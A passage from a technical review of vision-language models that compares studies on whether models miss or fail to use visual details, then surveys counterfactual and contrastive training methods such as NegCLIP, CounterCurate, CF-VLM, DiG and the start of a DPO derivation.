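Ge and colleagues avoid probes altogether and judge what a model has by whether it can answer. They collected 2,753 errors that zooming into the right place corrected, made by three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on V*, ZoomBench and TextVQA. For each error they kept the first view of the image the same and changed only what came with it, or in some tests replaced it. They tried four kinds of second look, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

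1. **Stored tokens.** The language model gets the region's existing visual tokens again, or gets them without the rest. The encoder does not run a second time.
2. **Isolation.** The encoder processes the region again at the same size, either as a crop or with its surroundings masked.
3. **Enlargement.** Software enlarges the pixels that the encoder has already received, so that they spread over more tokens. This adds no information about the scene.
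4. **New pixels.** The model gets a crop from the original photograph.

Ge and colleagues assigned each error to the first item on this list that corrected it. As a control, they performed the same operation on a random region of the same size. If this also corrected the answer, they did not count the correction, because almost any extra input can change an answer by chance.

In one of the errors, Qwen2.5-VL could not name the colour of something purple in a V* photograph that had been shrunk to a seventeenth of its pixels. A person could still see the purple in a crop of the shrunken image. The model failed both from the stored tokens and from that crop, but it answered correctly, without the original photograph, once software had enlarged the same crop eightfold in each direction.

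The table shows how the errors divide at this 17-fold reduction, averaged over the models. Some columns do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Cheapest second look that corrects the error | V* | ZoomBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored tokens | 13% | 12% | 5% |
| Isolation | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| Enlargement | 42% | 32% | 36% |
| New pixels | 23% | 41% | 50% |

Stored tokens corrected 4 to 19 per cent of the errors, depending on the model. Enlargement corrected 47 to 73 per cent when Ge and colleagues counted all the errors it could correct, including those that a method using less compute also corrected. Enlarging a random region corrected 1 to 3 per cent.

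A smaller share of the errors needed new pixels when the first view was sharper. With a fourfold reduction, only 12 to 23 per cent did, depending on the benchmark. Objects had to be enlarged to 6 to 12 times their first size in each direction before the models got nearly all the benefit, while text needed a factor of about 4 and became harder to read beyond that. When any amount of enlargement was allowed, 68 to 94 per cent of the errors at the 17-fold reduction needed no new pixels.

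These results count against the simplest version of the pixel view, since the shrunken image usually still contained the detail, but they do not show that the encoder preserved it. At the 17-fold reduction, the region around a typical V* target covered about four visual tokens. The encoder may have lost the purple when it produced those tokens, or the language model may have been unable to extract it from so few. Enlargement would help in both cases, so its success does not show which occurred. The failure with stored tokens does not show this either, because Ge and colleagues tried only the simplest ways of reusing tokens.

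The researchers also chose the region for the models, which would not normally get this help. When the models had to mark the region themselves on the most shrunken images, their boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19 to 62 per cent of questions. With those boxes, 33 to 78 per cent of the errors remained after every second look. In strongly shrunken images, finding a small object is often the bigger obstacle.

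### Boxes, answers and a pig with an extra leg

Outsiders cannot probe a closed model's vectors or feed its stored tokens back to it. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that needs only questions and answers. It measures seeing by asking the model to draw a box around every instance of the thing in question. It measures thinking by replacing the image with a correct written description and asking the question again, and it measures use by comparing the model's answers to two versions of an image.

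Let v and v′ be the two versions, q the question, C the model's answer and A the set of boxes it draws. Use is the probability that the answers differ, given that the boxes differ:

$$\text{USE} = \Pr\big[\,C(v,q) \ne C(v',q) \;\big|\; A(v,q) \nsim A(v',q)\,\big]$$

The symbol ≁ means the boxes differ in a way that matters to the question. For counting questions, it means the number of boxes differs.

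One pair consists of a picture of a pig and an edited copy in which the pig has an extra leg. When asked to box the legs, Qwen3-VL-8B draws one more box on the edited copy, so the pair is included in the USE score. When asked how many legs the pig has, the model gives the same answer for both pictures, which lowers the score. If a model's boxes changed on ten such pairs and its answer changed on only one of them, USE would be 10 per cent.

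The question is the same for both pictures, so a language prior alone cannot make the answers differ. The measure also doesn't require correct answers, but this means a change from one wrong number to another counts as use.

On edited pictures from *Vision Language Models are Biased*, USE was 10.9 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 24.6 per cent for InternVL3.5-8B. Step-by-step reasoning raised these figures only to 13.6 and 30.4 per cent. Placing each model's own boxes in the prompt before the question raised USE to 60.9 and 62.3 per cent. The models could answer nearly every question from a written description that stated the count, so reasoning was not the obstacle. On photographs from which an editor had removed an object, USE was 92.2 and 78.0 per cent even without the boxes.

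When Ding and colleagues replaced the edited pictures with plain grey images, a common control, 94.6 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers changed. That result alone would have led to the opposite conclusion, because it suggests that the model relied on the pictures. The model did use them, but mainly to recognize the animal or object, which prompted it to give the familiar count, such as the usual number of legs for a pig. It gave the familiar count 75.9 per cent of the time with the edited image and 16.6 per cent without an image.

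Despite the low USE scores, only a minority of errors on these pictures were clear cases of a model locating a detail but not using it. When images were limited to 256 visual tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B drew the right boxes but gave the wrong answer on 26.5 per cent of the questions, and got both wrong on 69.3 per cent. The first group made up about 28 per cent of its errors. For InternVL3.5-8B the figure was about 4 per cent. Drawing the boxes before answering raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on these pictures from 8.1 to 29.8 per cent at a higher token limit, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's from 10.5 to 7.2 per cent because its boxes were usually wrong.

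Box-drawing tests can underestimate what a model sees, though. On V*, InternVL3.5-8B boxed the target correctly for 0.5 per cent of the questions but answered 52.9 per cent correctly, compared with 35.1 per cent without the image. It must have seen some targets that it could not box. A wrong box also does not show whether the encoder captured the detail, because the language model writes the coordinates and may fail to use the detail, as it may when answering questions.

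### Why the estimates disagree

The three methods give very different shares of errors in which the model had the detail:

| Study | Questions | What counts as having the detail | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veikherman and colleagues | Colour, material or shape of an object | A trained probe finds it in the object's region | 84.4% and 70.0% |
| Ge and colleagues | Small objects and text, 17-fold reduction | The model answers correctly from its stored tokens | 4 to 19% |
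| Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | Counts on edited pictures | The model draws the right boxes | 28% |
| Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | V* | The model draws the right boxes | 6% |

The results disagree partly because the studies used different questions. VELens was tested on annotated objects in ordinary photographs at the models' normal input size. Ge and colleagues started from errors that zooming corrects, which tend to involve small targets, and the figures in the table come from the images they shrank most. With a fourfold reduction, stored tokens corrected 11 to 30 per cent of the errors.

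The rest comes from the meaning of "encoded". A trained probe needs only a faint but regular trace of the colour, and it is given the object's location. To answer correctly from stored tokens, the language model has to extract the colour by itself, with the weights it already has. A probe may well recover a detail that the language model cannot.

The two studies' results are much closer when both are judged by the model's answers. Extra attention corrected about a quarter of the errors in which VELens had found the evidence. If that rate holds for both models, extra attention would correct 21 per cent of all LLaVA-1.6's errors (0.844 × 0.252) and 18 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's, both within the range for stored tokens at the fourfold reduction. For perhaps a fifth of such errors, then, there is direct evidence that the model could have answered correctly from the visual tokens it had. A classifier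 can find the detail in a much larger share, but nobody has shown that the language model could use it without further training.

### Whether the results hold for larger models

Nearly all these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger language model may use more of the visual information it receives. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31.0 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter language model to 36.9 with 13 billion and 49.4 with 34 billion, while the accuracy of the probe on its encoder stayed at about 90. The gap between the model and the probe shrank by nearly a third but was still more than 40 points.

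Results for use are less encouraging, and a fourfold increase in model size evidently does not solve the problem. On the edited pictures, Ding and colleagues measured USE at 19.6 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 10.9 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version. On photographs with an object removed, the larger model scored lower, at 84.2 per cent against 92.2 per cent for the smaller one.

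The cause of errors also depends on input size. GPT-6 Astra keeps most photographs at their original size, so the results for 17-fold reduction hardly apply to it. As the first view gets sharper, fewer errors need new pixels, and stored tokens or isolation can correct more of the remaining ones. At its sharpest setting, a 2.8-fold reduction, InternVL3 made 42 errors on V* that zooming corrected. None of them needed new pixels, and stored tokens corrected 40 per cent. If the trend continues, unused detail will account for a larger share of the strongest models' errors, even as the total falls. But this is an extrapolation from small models and mostly easy questions. GPT-6 Astra's worst results are in counting large numbers of objects, which none of these studies tested.

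Probes may also become harder to interpret as encoders grow. Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of DINOv2, and accuracy at naming objects' typical colours from grey photographs rose with each increase in size, from 41.8 to 48.0 per cent. Larger encoders apparently contain more information about objects, which helps a probe predict colours that the photographs don't show.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

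Determining whether the detail is missing or unused takes both probes and experiments that change the model itself. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, using simple scatter plots and three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ran a model on two plots that differed in the position of a dot, then copied the encoder's vectors for the patches around the dot from the first run into the second. If the model then gave the dot's position in the first plot, those vectors had determined its answer.

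At the encoder's first layer, copying the dot's patches changed the answer every time. At deeper layers it worked less often, because information about the dot had spread to other patches. Probes could read the right coordinates from the encoder even when the model stated the wrong ones. Giving the models the right coordinates as text greatly improved their answers about one or a few dots, so Tartaglini and colleagues place the fault between the encoder and the language model. However, the coordinates generally worsened answers to questions about a pattern among many dots, such as a correlation.

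A decisive experiment would apply such methods to ordinary photographs. Researchers could make several thousand pairs that differ in one detail, such as a traffic light that is red in one and green in the other, and select the pairs that a model gets wrong. Knowing the typical colour of an object cannot solve such a pair, because it gives the same answer for both photographs. They would then make two changes, separately:

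- Retrain only the language model on other pairs, keeping the encoder and connector frozen so that the visual tokens stay the same.
- Leave the language model as it is, and add an enlarged view of the detail.

The two results together would sort the errors:

| | Enlarged view corrects the error | Enlarged view does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Retraining corrects the error** | The tokens held the detail in a form the model could not yet read | The tokens held the detail, and the model did not use it even when it was clear |
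| **Retraining does not** | The detail was probably missing from the tokens | The cause is elsewhere, such as missing knowledge or a wrong label |

The researchers should edit both photographs in each pair, so that the retrained model cannot learn to detect traces of editing instead of the colour. They could also check the result by swapping the visual tokens of the edited region between the two photographs. If the retrained model uses the traffic light's colour, its answer should change with the swap.

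Parts of this experiment have been done. The cube-counting study retrained only the language model of Qwen3.5-27B, and Ge and colleagues supplied enlarged views. None of the studies described here applied both changes to the same errors. The experiment would have to cover positions and counts as well as colours, and include the largest open models. Companies with closed models would have to run it on those models themselves.

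## The case for training on counterfactual and contrastive pairs

Two photographs that differ only in the colour of a traffic light can show whether a model uses that colour. Many researchers think models should also train on such pairs. They believe models misread details because ordinary training data lets them do well without those details, and that examples differing in a single fact would remove that shortcut.

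In papers on this idea, "counterfactual" can describe either a question about an imagined change to a picture or a training example in which somebody has altered a fact.

### Questions about imagined changes

*What If the TV Was Off?* (Letian Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) introduces C-VQA, a benchmark that tests how models handle imagined changes. The pictures stay as they are, and each question adds a supposition. For example, one picture includes a cat on a television screen, and the model has to work out how many cats there would be if the TV was off.

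C-VQA has 3,144 questions about photographs, adapted from an older set called VQAv2. In some counting questions, a supposition changes the number directly by adding or removing two objects. In others, it changes the number indirectly, as with the television. In most yes-or-no questions, the supposition reverses the original answer. The table gives accuracy on the original questions, then on the versions with a supposition.

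| Model | Count, direct change | Count, indirect change | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (13B) | 31.2%, then 31.2% | 38.3%, then 31.4% | 67.3%, then 64.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 62.0%, then 41.0% | 66.4%, then 41.2% | 88.0%, then 60.7% |
| InstructBLIP (13B) | 63.5%, then 41.7% | 63.4%, then 39.7% | 86.6%, then 61.8% |
| GPT-4V | 50.4%, then 14.6% | 56.8%, then 40.7% | 65.9%, then 48.0% |

GPT-4V answered only a tenth of the questions, so its scores are not comparable with the others.

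Most of these drops probably have little to do with vision. When a question supposes that two objects are gone, the model needs to see the same things as before and then subtract two, yet LLaVA-1.5 lost 21 points. The choice of language model also made a large difference. On yes-or-no questions, InstructBLIP lost 33.5 points when its language model was the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 9.2 when it was FlanT5. Some questions, such as whether a cat would be asleep if it was woken up, can be answered without the picture.

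Letian Zhang and colleagues also made 3,000 questions about computer-drawn flowers and dots. The 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP scored 26.9 per cent on the original versions, where guessing would score 25. It scored 25.7 per cent on the versions that added a supposition, but because it could not count the flowers even without one, this score does not show whether it can imagine a change.

In a counterfactual training pair, the altered fact appears in a second image, a second caption, or both, so the model doesn't have to imagine it.

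### Why a model can ignore word order

The argument for training on such pairs starts with CLIP's training task, which is to pick the right caption for an image out of a large batch. If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, those two words are enough to identify it, and CLIP can succeed without encoding that the horse is eating the grass. Researchers use the term "bag-of-words model" for a model that registers words but not their arrangement.

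Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how far this shortcut goes. They shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and asked CLIP and similar models to match the scrambled captions with their images. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. They also did only slightly worse when the researchers left the captions intact but cut each image into strips or squares and rearranged the pieces.

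In the ARO benchmark, the wrong caption has nearly the same words as the right one. CLIP chose correctly between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. It scored 62 per cent when the captions swapped the attributes of two objects, while BLIP, a related model, scored 88.

CLIP was somewhat sensitive to word order. It picked the original COCO caption from among four scrambled versions 46 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The retrieval results show only that CLIP could have succeeded without word order, which does not prove that it failed to learn it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) narrows the criticism further, to how CLIP matches images with text.

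Still, the argument about incentives is sound. A pure bag-of-words model gives two captions with the same words the same vector, so an image is equally similar to both. If both are in the batch, the correct caption can get a probability of at most one half, and the loss for that image cannot fall below −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Without the second caption, the loss can fall almost to zero.

Winoground, a benchmark from 2022, consists of contrastive pairs. Each of its 400 cases has two images and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order, like "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". The text score is the percentage of cases where a model picks the right caption for both images, the image score is the percentage where it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score is the percentage where it does both. Guessing would give about 25, 25 and 17 per cent.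 *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 31.3, 11.3 and 9.0 for CLIP. The image and group scores are below chance, which can happen when a model picks the same image for both captions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that Winoground is also hard because some of its cases require common sense or knowledge of the world. They add that 400 cases are too few to measure separate skills, so they built ARO with more than 50,000.

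### NegCLIP and the swapped caption

The proposed remedy, NegCLIP, adds the missing hard negatives to each training batch. A program makes a negative from each caption by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". For each image, the batch also includes one of its three most similar images, with that image's captions.

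The image half of CLIP's loss then has twice as many captions to choose from. If s<sub>ik</sub> is the similarity between image i and caption k, and s<sup>−</sup><sub>ik</sub> its similarity to the altered version of caption k, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s^{-}_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The text half skips the altered captions, because no image matches them.

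Suppose the batch contains the photograph of the horse and zebra and a photograph of a red bus. As in the earlier example of the owl and the bus, the similarity is 0.3 for the right caption and 0.1 for the wrong one, and τ = 0.1. Without altered captions, the loss is again only 0.13.

Now add an altered version of each caption. A bag-of-words model gives the swapped horse-and-zebra caption the same similarity as the right one, 0.3. The altered bus caption stays at 0.1. The probability of the right caption becomes

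$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + e^{3} + e^{1} + e^{1}} = \frac{20.1}{45.6} = 0.44$$

and the loss rises to 0.82. If the model learns to encode which animal is eating, and the swapped caption's similarity drops to 0.1, the probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of CLIP this way on COCO. Accuracy rose from 63 to 81 per cent on ARO's relation test, from 62 to 71 on its attribute test, and from 46 to 86 on picking out the unscrambled COCO caption. The model remained about as good at ordinary image classification and retrieval.

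Fine-tuning on COCO helps even without hard negatives, so part of the gain credited to hard negatives may come from the fine-tuning alone. Li and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data*, list results that separate the two effects. On ARO's relations and attributes, CLIP averages 61.1 per cent, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning on COCO and 76.0 for NegCLIP, which adds hard negatives. The hard negatives therefore account for most of the improvement on ARO. But on SugarCrepe, a test whose wrong captions read more naturally, the scores are 73.4, 79.9 and 82.5, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about 70 per cent of the gain.

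Jia and colleagues report that NegCLIP scored slightly below the original CLIP on both Winoground measures, with a text score of 29.3 per cent and a group score of 8.0 per cent.

### How CounterCurate makes its pairs

NegCLIP's altered captions have no matching images. *CounterCurate* (Jianrui Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) adds a matching image for each altered caption, so each pair has two images and two captions, with each caption right for one image and wrong for the other. It starts from Flickr30k Entities, a collection of captioned photographs with boxes around the objects, and uses a different method for each kind of fact.

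If one object's bounding box lies entirely to the left of another's, a program writes a caption such as "a bike is to the left of a woman". The altered caption replaces "left" with "right", and the altered image is the photograph flipped horizontally.

**Above and below.** The program swaps the centres of the two boxes and keeps their sizes, because flipping the photograph vertically would turn the whole scene upside down. GPT-4 expands the caption into a more natural description, and GLIGEN, an image generator that can place objects in given boxes, draws a new picture.

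In a counting pair, the caption for a photograph of three cats and four dogs changes to four cats and three dogs, and GLIGEN paints a cat over one of the dogs. If the objects overlap, GLIGEN instead paints a plant over one object and anything that object overlaps, and the caption changes to match.

**Attributes and objects.** GPT-4V receives a photograph and its caption and writes up to three altered captions. One replaces a noun, one replaces an adjective and one swaps two words or phrases. A swap might turn "a man wearing a black shirt and blue jeans" into "a man wearing a blue shirt and black jeans". OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 then creates an image from each new caption.

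These methods differ in how well they isolate one fact. A flipped photograph keeps the objects, lighting and colours of the original. A DALL-E 3 picture is made from the altered caption, so the man, the street and the style may all change too. When people checked 300 of these pictures, 84.67 per cent matched their captions, so roughly one in seven gave the model a false example.

### The same pairs in CLIP and LLaVA

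CLIP trains on the pairs with its usual contrastive loss. Jianrui Zhang and colleagues keep both halves of a pair in the same batch, so the model always has to tell each image from the one most like it.

LLaVA-1.5 doesn't learn by choosing from a batch of captions, so the pairs were rewritten as conversations and the model was trained to predict the right answer token by token. Counterfactual pairs remove a shortcut here too. If a photograph and its mirror image come with the same question but need opposite answers, a model that relies only on its language prior gives the same probabilities for both. The best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half, which gives a loss of 0.69 on the deciding token. A model can only get a lower loss by using information from the image.

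The researchers set aside a fifth of the position pairs for testing. CLIP's score is the share of images for which it rates the right caption above the wrong one. LLaVA-1.5 had to choose between the two captions.

| Model | Left and right | Above and below | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP | 50.6% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| CLIP with CounterCurate | 75.9% | 91.5% | 84.9% |
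| LLaVA-1.5 | 61.8% | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with CounterCurate | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.0% |

Overall, CLIP gained 33 points and LLaVA-1.5 gained 37.

The left-right result is more convincing than the above-below one. In the above-below pairs, the original arrangement comes with a real photograph and the reversed one with a generated picture. A model could learn that odd arrangements, such as a hat below a shoe, go with pictures that look generated, whereas the mirrored photographs in the left-right pairs offer no comparable clue. Jianrui Zhang and colleagues reply that "above" and "below" occur equally often, but a model could still use the plausibility of the caption as a shortcut. This shortcut may be one reason why CLIP did so much better on above and below than on left and right.

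The result for LLaVA-1.5 also helps show where the errors come from. Its training followed LLaVA's own recipe, which leaves the CLIP encoder unchanged, so the improvement on left and right must have come from the projector and the language model. The encoder's output therefore already contained enough information to answer nearly all of these questions. This agrees with Li, Koh and Du's results on left and right.

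Counting improved much less. In a test drawn from a separate dataset, PointQA-LookTwice, models had to choose between the true number of objects and that number plus one. CLIP's accuracy rose from 57.5 to 68.5 per cent. LLaVA-1.5's rose from 44.9 to 50.7 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

### CounterCurate against GPT-4V on SugarCrepe

Training on the attribute pairs raised LLaVA-1.5's score on SugarCrepe above GPT-4V's:

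| Difference in the wrong caption | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 with CounterCurate | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | 86.0% | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Replaces a detail | 92.4% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| Swaps two details | 86.0% | 90.9% | 88.2% |
| All questions | 89.3% | 94.2% | 92.2% |

Most of the gain comes from rejecting captions with an added detail. On captions that replaced one relation with another, such as "beside" with "behind", accuracy fell from 87.1 to 85.9 per cent. GPT-4V had no special training for this kind of question, so its lower score does not mean that its vision is worse.

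LLaVA-1.5 reached 91.2 per cent after training on only 2.5 per cent of the pairs, achieving nearly two fifths of the full improvement. Some of that gain could have come from the model getting used to the format. CLIP, which only compares similarities and has no format to learn, barely changed when trained on the same share.

CounterCurate raised CLIP's score on SugarCrepe from 79.5 to about 86 per cent, against 84.9 for NegCLIP. That lead depends on how the test's seven question types, which contain very different numbers of questions, are weighted. When each type counts equally, as in the table published by Li and Li, CounterCurate scores 82.8 and NegCLIP 82.5.

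Jianrui Zhang and colleagues also checked for side effects. After training on a mixture of the attribute pairs and LLaVA's original data, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 35.4 to 39.5 on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions, and its text score on Winoground rose from 65.9 to 69.2 per cent. The pairs did no general harm, but they did not make the model better at telling whether an object is present. Its score on POPE, which tests this, slipped from 85.9 to 85.6.

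### Altering the caption, the image or both

The CounterCurate experiments on CLIP indicate why both halves of the pair matter:

| Extra training material | Left and right | Above and below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Altered images only | 54.4% | 56.8% |
| Altered captions only | 55.9% | 62.3% |
| Both | 70.0% | 91.2% |
| Both, with each pair in the same batch | 75.9% | 91.5% |

Training on both altered captions and images that match them has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. If training alters only the captions, an altered caption is always wrong, so a model can learn to reject it from its wording. When each caption also has a matching image, the wording alone doesn't indicate whether the caption is correct.

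By contrast, Li and Li found that altered captions helped more than altered images when they added both to COCO to train CLIP. The average score across four benchmarks was 69.3 per cent with real data only, 69.8 with generated images added, 74.0 with generated captions added and 74.5 with both. In all four benchmarks, the model chooses between captions for a single image, which may favour training on captions. Li and Li suspect that generated images also contain more telltale flaws than generated captions.

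Li and Li then improved the generated images by feeding features of the original photograph into the image generator and matching the style of the result to the photograph, so that less would change by accident. This raised the average somewhat, to 75.6 per cent. They also added a loss that concentrates on hard pairs but ignores those where the supposedly wrong caption fits far better than the right one, since these are probably mislabelled. This raised the average to 77.4 per cent.

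Jia and colleagues reduced mistakes in the pictures by generating each object separately, placing the objects at set coordinates and blending them into one scene. In a check of 3,000 pictures, 98.8 per cent had objects in the intended positions, compared with 81.7 per cent when the generator worked from one overall description. For relationships between objects, the figures were 95.2 and 76.9 per cent.

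Training CLIP on 300,000 of these pictures raised its score on ARO's relations from 59.9 to 85.7 per cent. Even with nearly faultless pictures, the gains were far smaller on Winoground, whose captions are written by hand. CLIP's image score there rose from 11.3 to 19.5 per cent, and its text score rose from 31.3 to 32.8 per cent, a difference of six cases.

### CF-VLM's three losses

Jusheng Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CF-VLM*, changed the loss as well as the data. A language model rewrites a caption by changing one attribute, object or event, for instance from hitting a ball to missing it, and the image generator SDXL draws the result. The training loss has three parts:

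$$L = L_{\text{align}} + 0.45\,L_{\text{scene}} + 0.55\,L_{\text{edit}}$$

L<sub>align</sub> is CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss. The other two use the similarity S between an image and a caption. Let I and T be the original image and caption, I′<sub>k</sub> and T′<sub>k</sub> a fully altered pair, and I″<sub>j</sub> an image with one small edit. Then

$$L_{\text{scene}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\; S(I'_k, T'_k) - S(I,T) + 0.25\big)$$

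$$L_{\text{edit}} = \max\big(0,\; \max_j S(I''_j, T) - S(I,T) + 0.30\big)$$

L<sub>edit</sub> applies the argument for counterfactual pairs. Suppose the caption "a red apple" has a similarity of 0.30 to the original photograph and 0.25 to a copy with a green apple. The loss is 0.25 − 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.25, and it reaches zero only when the caption's similarity to the original is at least 0.30 higher than its similarity to the copy. That is nearly the largest gap possible for images as close together as the CLIP-blind pairs, so training has to move the vectors of edited images away from those of the originals.

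L<sub>scene</sub> is harder to justify because it pushes the similarity between the altered image and its altered caption below that of the original pair, even though the altered pair also matches. A green apple captioned "a green apple" matches as well as a red apple captioned "a red apple". A model may satisfy this term most easily by recognizing generated pictures.

On three tests that ask a model to tell a right caption from a slightly wrong one, the results were:

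| Model and training | ConMe | ARO | VL-CheckList |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 49.7% | 60.8% | 71.3% |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 54.4% | 71.2% | 74.6% |
| CLIP, CF-VLM | 59.1% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Qwen-VL, no further training | 79.5% | 79.9% | 86.6% |
| Qwen-VL, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.6% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen-VL, wrong captions added | 84.1% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Qwen-VL, CF-VLM | 87.6% | 93.2% | 90.6% |

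For Qwen-VL, the gain was 3 to 6 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same source of images, which is the fair comparison. On POPE, the gain was about one point or less.

Jusheng Zhang and colleagues ran their ablations on CLIP, removing one component at a time. Leaving out L<sub>edit</sub> lowered the ConMe score from 59.1 to 57.9 per cent, and leaving out L<sub>scene</sub> lowered it to 58.0, so neither term is decisive. As in CounterCurate, altering both images and captions worked better than altering either alone. ARO scores were 78.7 per cent with altered captions alone, 78.3 with altered images alone and 89.4 with both.

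Removing one type of edit lowered accuracy on the matching type of question. The drop was 2.2 points for replaced attributes, 2.9 for replaced objects, and 3.3 for replaced relations. This is evidence that the content of the pairs matters, and not just the amount of extra training.

Other parts of the paper raise doubts. The main text describes an equal mix of factual and counterfactual samples in each batch, but parts of the appendix give four counterfactual samples for each factual one. The paper names the base model as Qwen-VL in some places and Qwen2.5-VL in others. The version based on CLIP classified only 8.8 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, whereas the released CLIP of that size gets about 63 per cent right. Either the training started largely from scratch or it erased most of what CLIP had learned, and either way a high score on ARO is a poor guide to the model's general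 ability.

### Finding the differences with DiG

*DiG* (Zhou Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to draw a box around every difference between two nearly identical pictures, without telling it how many there are. CounterCurate and CF-VLM never require a model to locate the differences between two images.

The pictures come from Blender, a 3D graphics program. A script places simple objects in a scene and renders it, then changes the shape, colour, size or material of some objects, or adds or removes objects, and renders it again. Nothing else changes, and the exact location of each difference is known from the script. This avoids the accidental changes and wrong labels that come with generated photographs.

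The model is trained with reinforcement learning. It makes several attempts at each pair, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The reward is higher when an attempt finds all the differences without false alarms, and when its boxes fit closely. If there are three differences and the model draws four boxes, three of them right, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 1, and the F1 part of the reward is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75 = 0.86. At first the model finds almost nothing and gets almost no reward, so the 4,800 training pairs start with one difference each, then two, then a varying number up to four.

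Zhou Tao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL and tested them on existing benchmarks, made up largely of photographs:

| Test | 4B | 4B with DiG | 8B | 8B with DiG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| V* (small objects) | 79.1% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| MMVP (CLIP-blind pairs) | 80.0% | 79.0% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| POPE (presence of objects) | 88.3% | 88.5% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
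| Average of seven perception tests | 78.9% | 79.9% | 79.3% | 80.5% |

The training pictures look nothing like the ones in these benchmarks, so familiarity with the test material cannot explain the gains. But the gains are small. The 8-billion-parameter model answered four more of the 191 questions on V* correctly. On MMVP, which also uses image pairs, one model improved slightly and the other got slightly worse.

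The models improved more at finding an object from a description. On one part of RefCOCO, a standard test of this skill, the larger model's accuracy rose from 81.7 to 86.4 per cent. Models answer RefCOCO questions by drawing a box, and DiG gives them thousands of rounds of practice at this, which Zhou Tao and colleagues acknowledge is part of the reason for the improvement. Their main experiments do not include a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on single images, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from comparing two images.

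## Counterfactual images in preference training and reinforcement learning

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. Developers often use it to stop a model from mentioning things that are not in the picture. It could also help correct misread details, but a model can learn which answers are preferred without using the picture. Several groups have therefore added counterfactual images to the training.

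### Direct preference optimization

Older methods trained a separate model to give each answer a score, called a reward, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither step.

Let m be the image, q the question and y an answer. Let π<sub>θ</sub> be the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> a frozen copy from before training. Reinforcement learning would seek a high reward r while staying close to π<sub>ref</sub>, and a constant β sets how close. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best model under that aim is

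$$\pi^*(y \mid m,q) = \frac{1}{Z(m,q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\,e^{r(m,q,y)/\beta}$$

Z is a normalizing term, a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward, and putting the model in training in place of the best one, gives

$$r(m,q,y) = g(m,y) + \beta \log Z(m,q), \qquad g(m,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}$$

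The quantity g is positive if training has made the answer more likely. DPO assumes that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(m,q,y) − r(m,q,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>). Both rewards contain the same β log Z, which cancels, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(g(m,y) - g(m,y')\big)$$

It starts at 0.69, when both values of g are zero, and falls as the gap between them widens.

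The formula doesn't require that gap to depend on the image. Suppose the better answer describes a kitchen with a stove, and the worse one adds a sink that isn't in the image. The model can reduce the loss by making the word "sink" less likely for every kitchen image, including those that show one.

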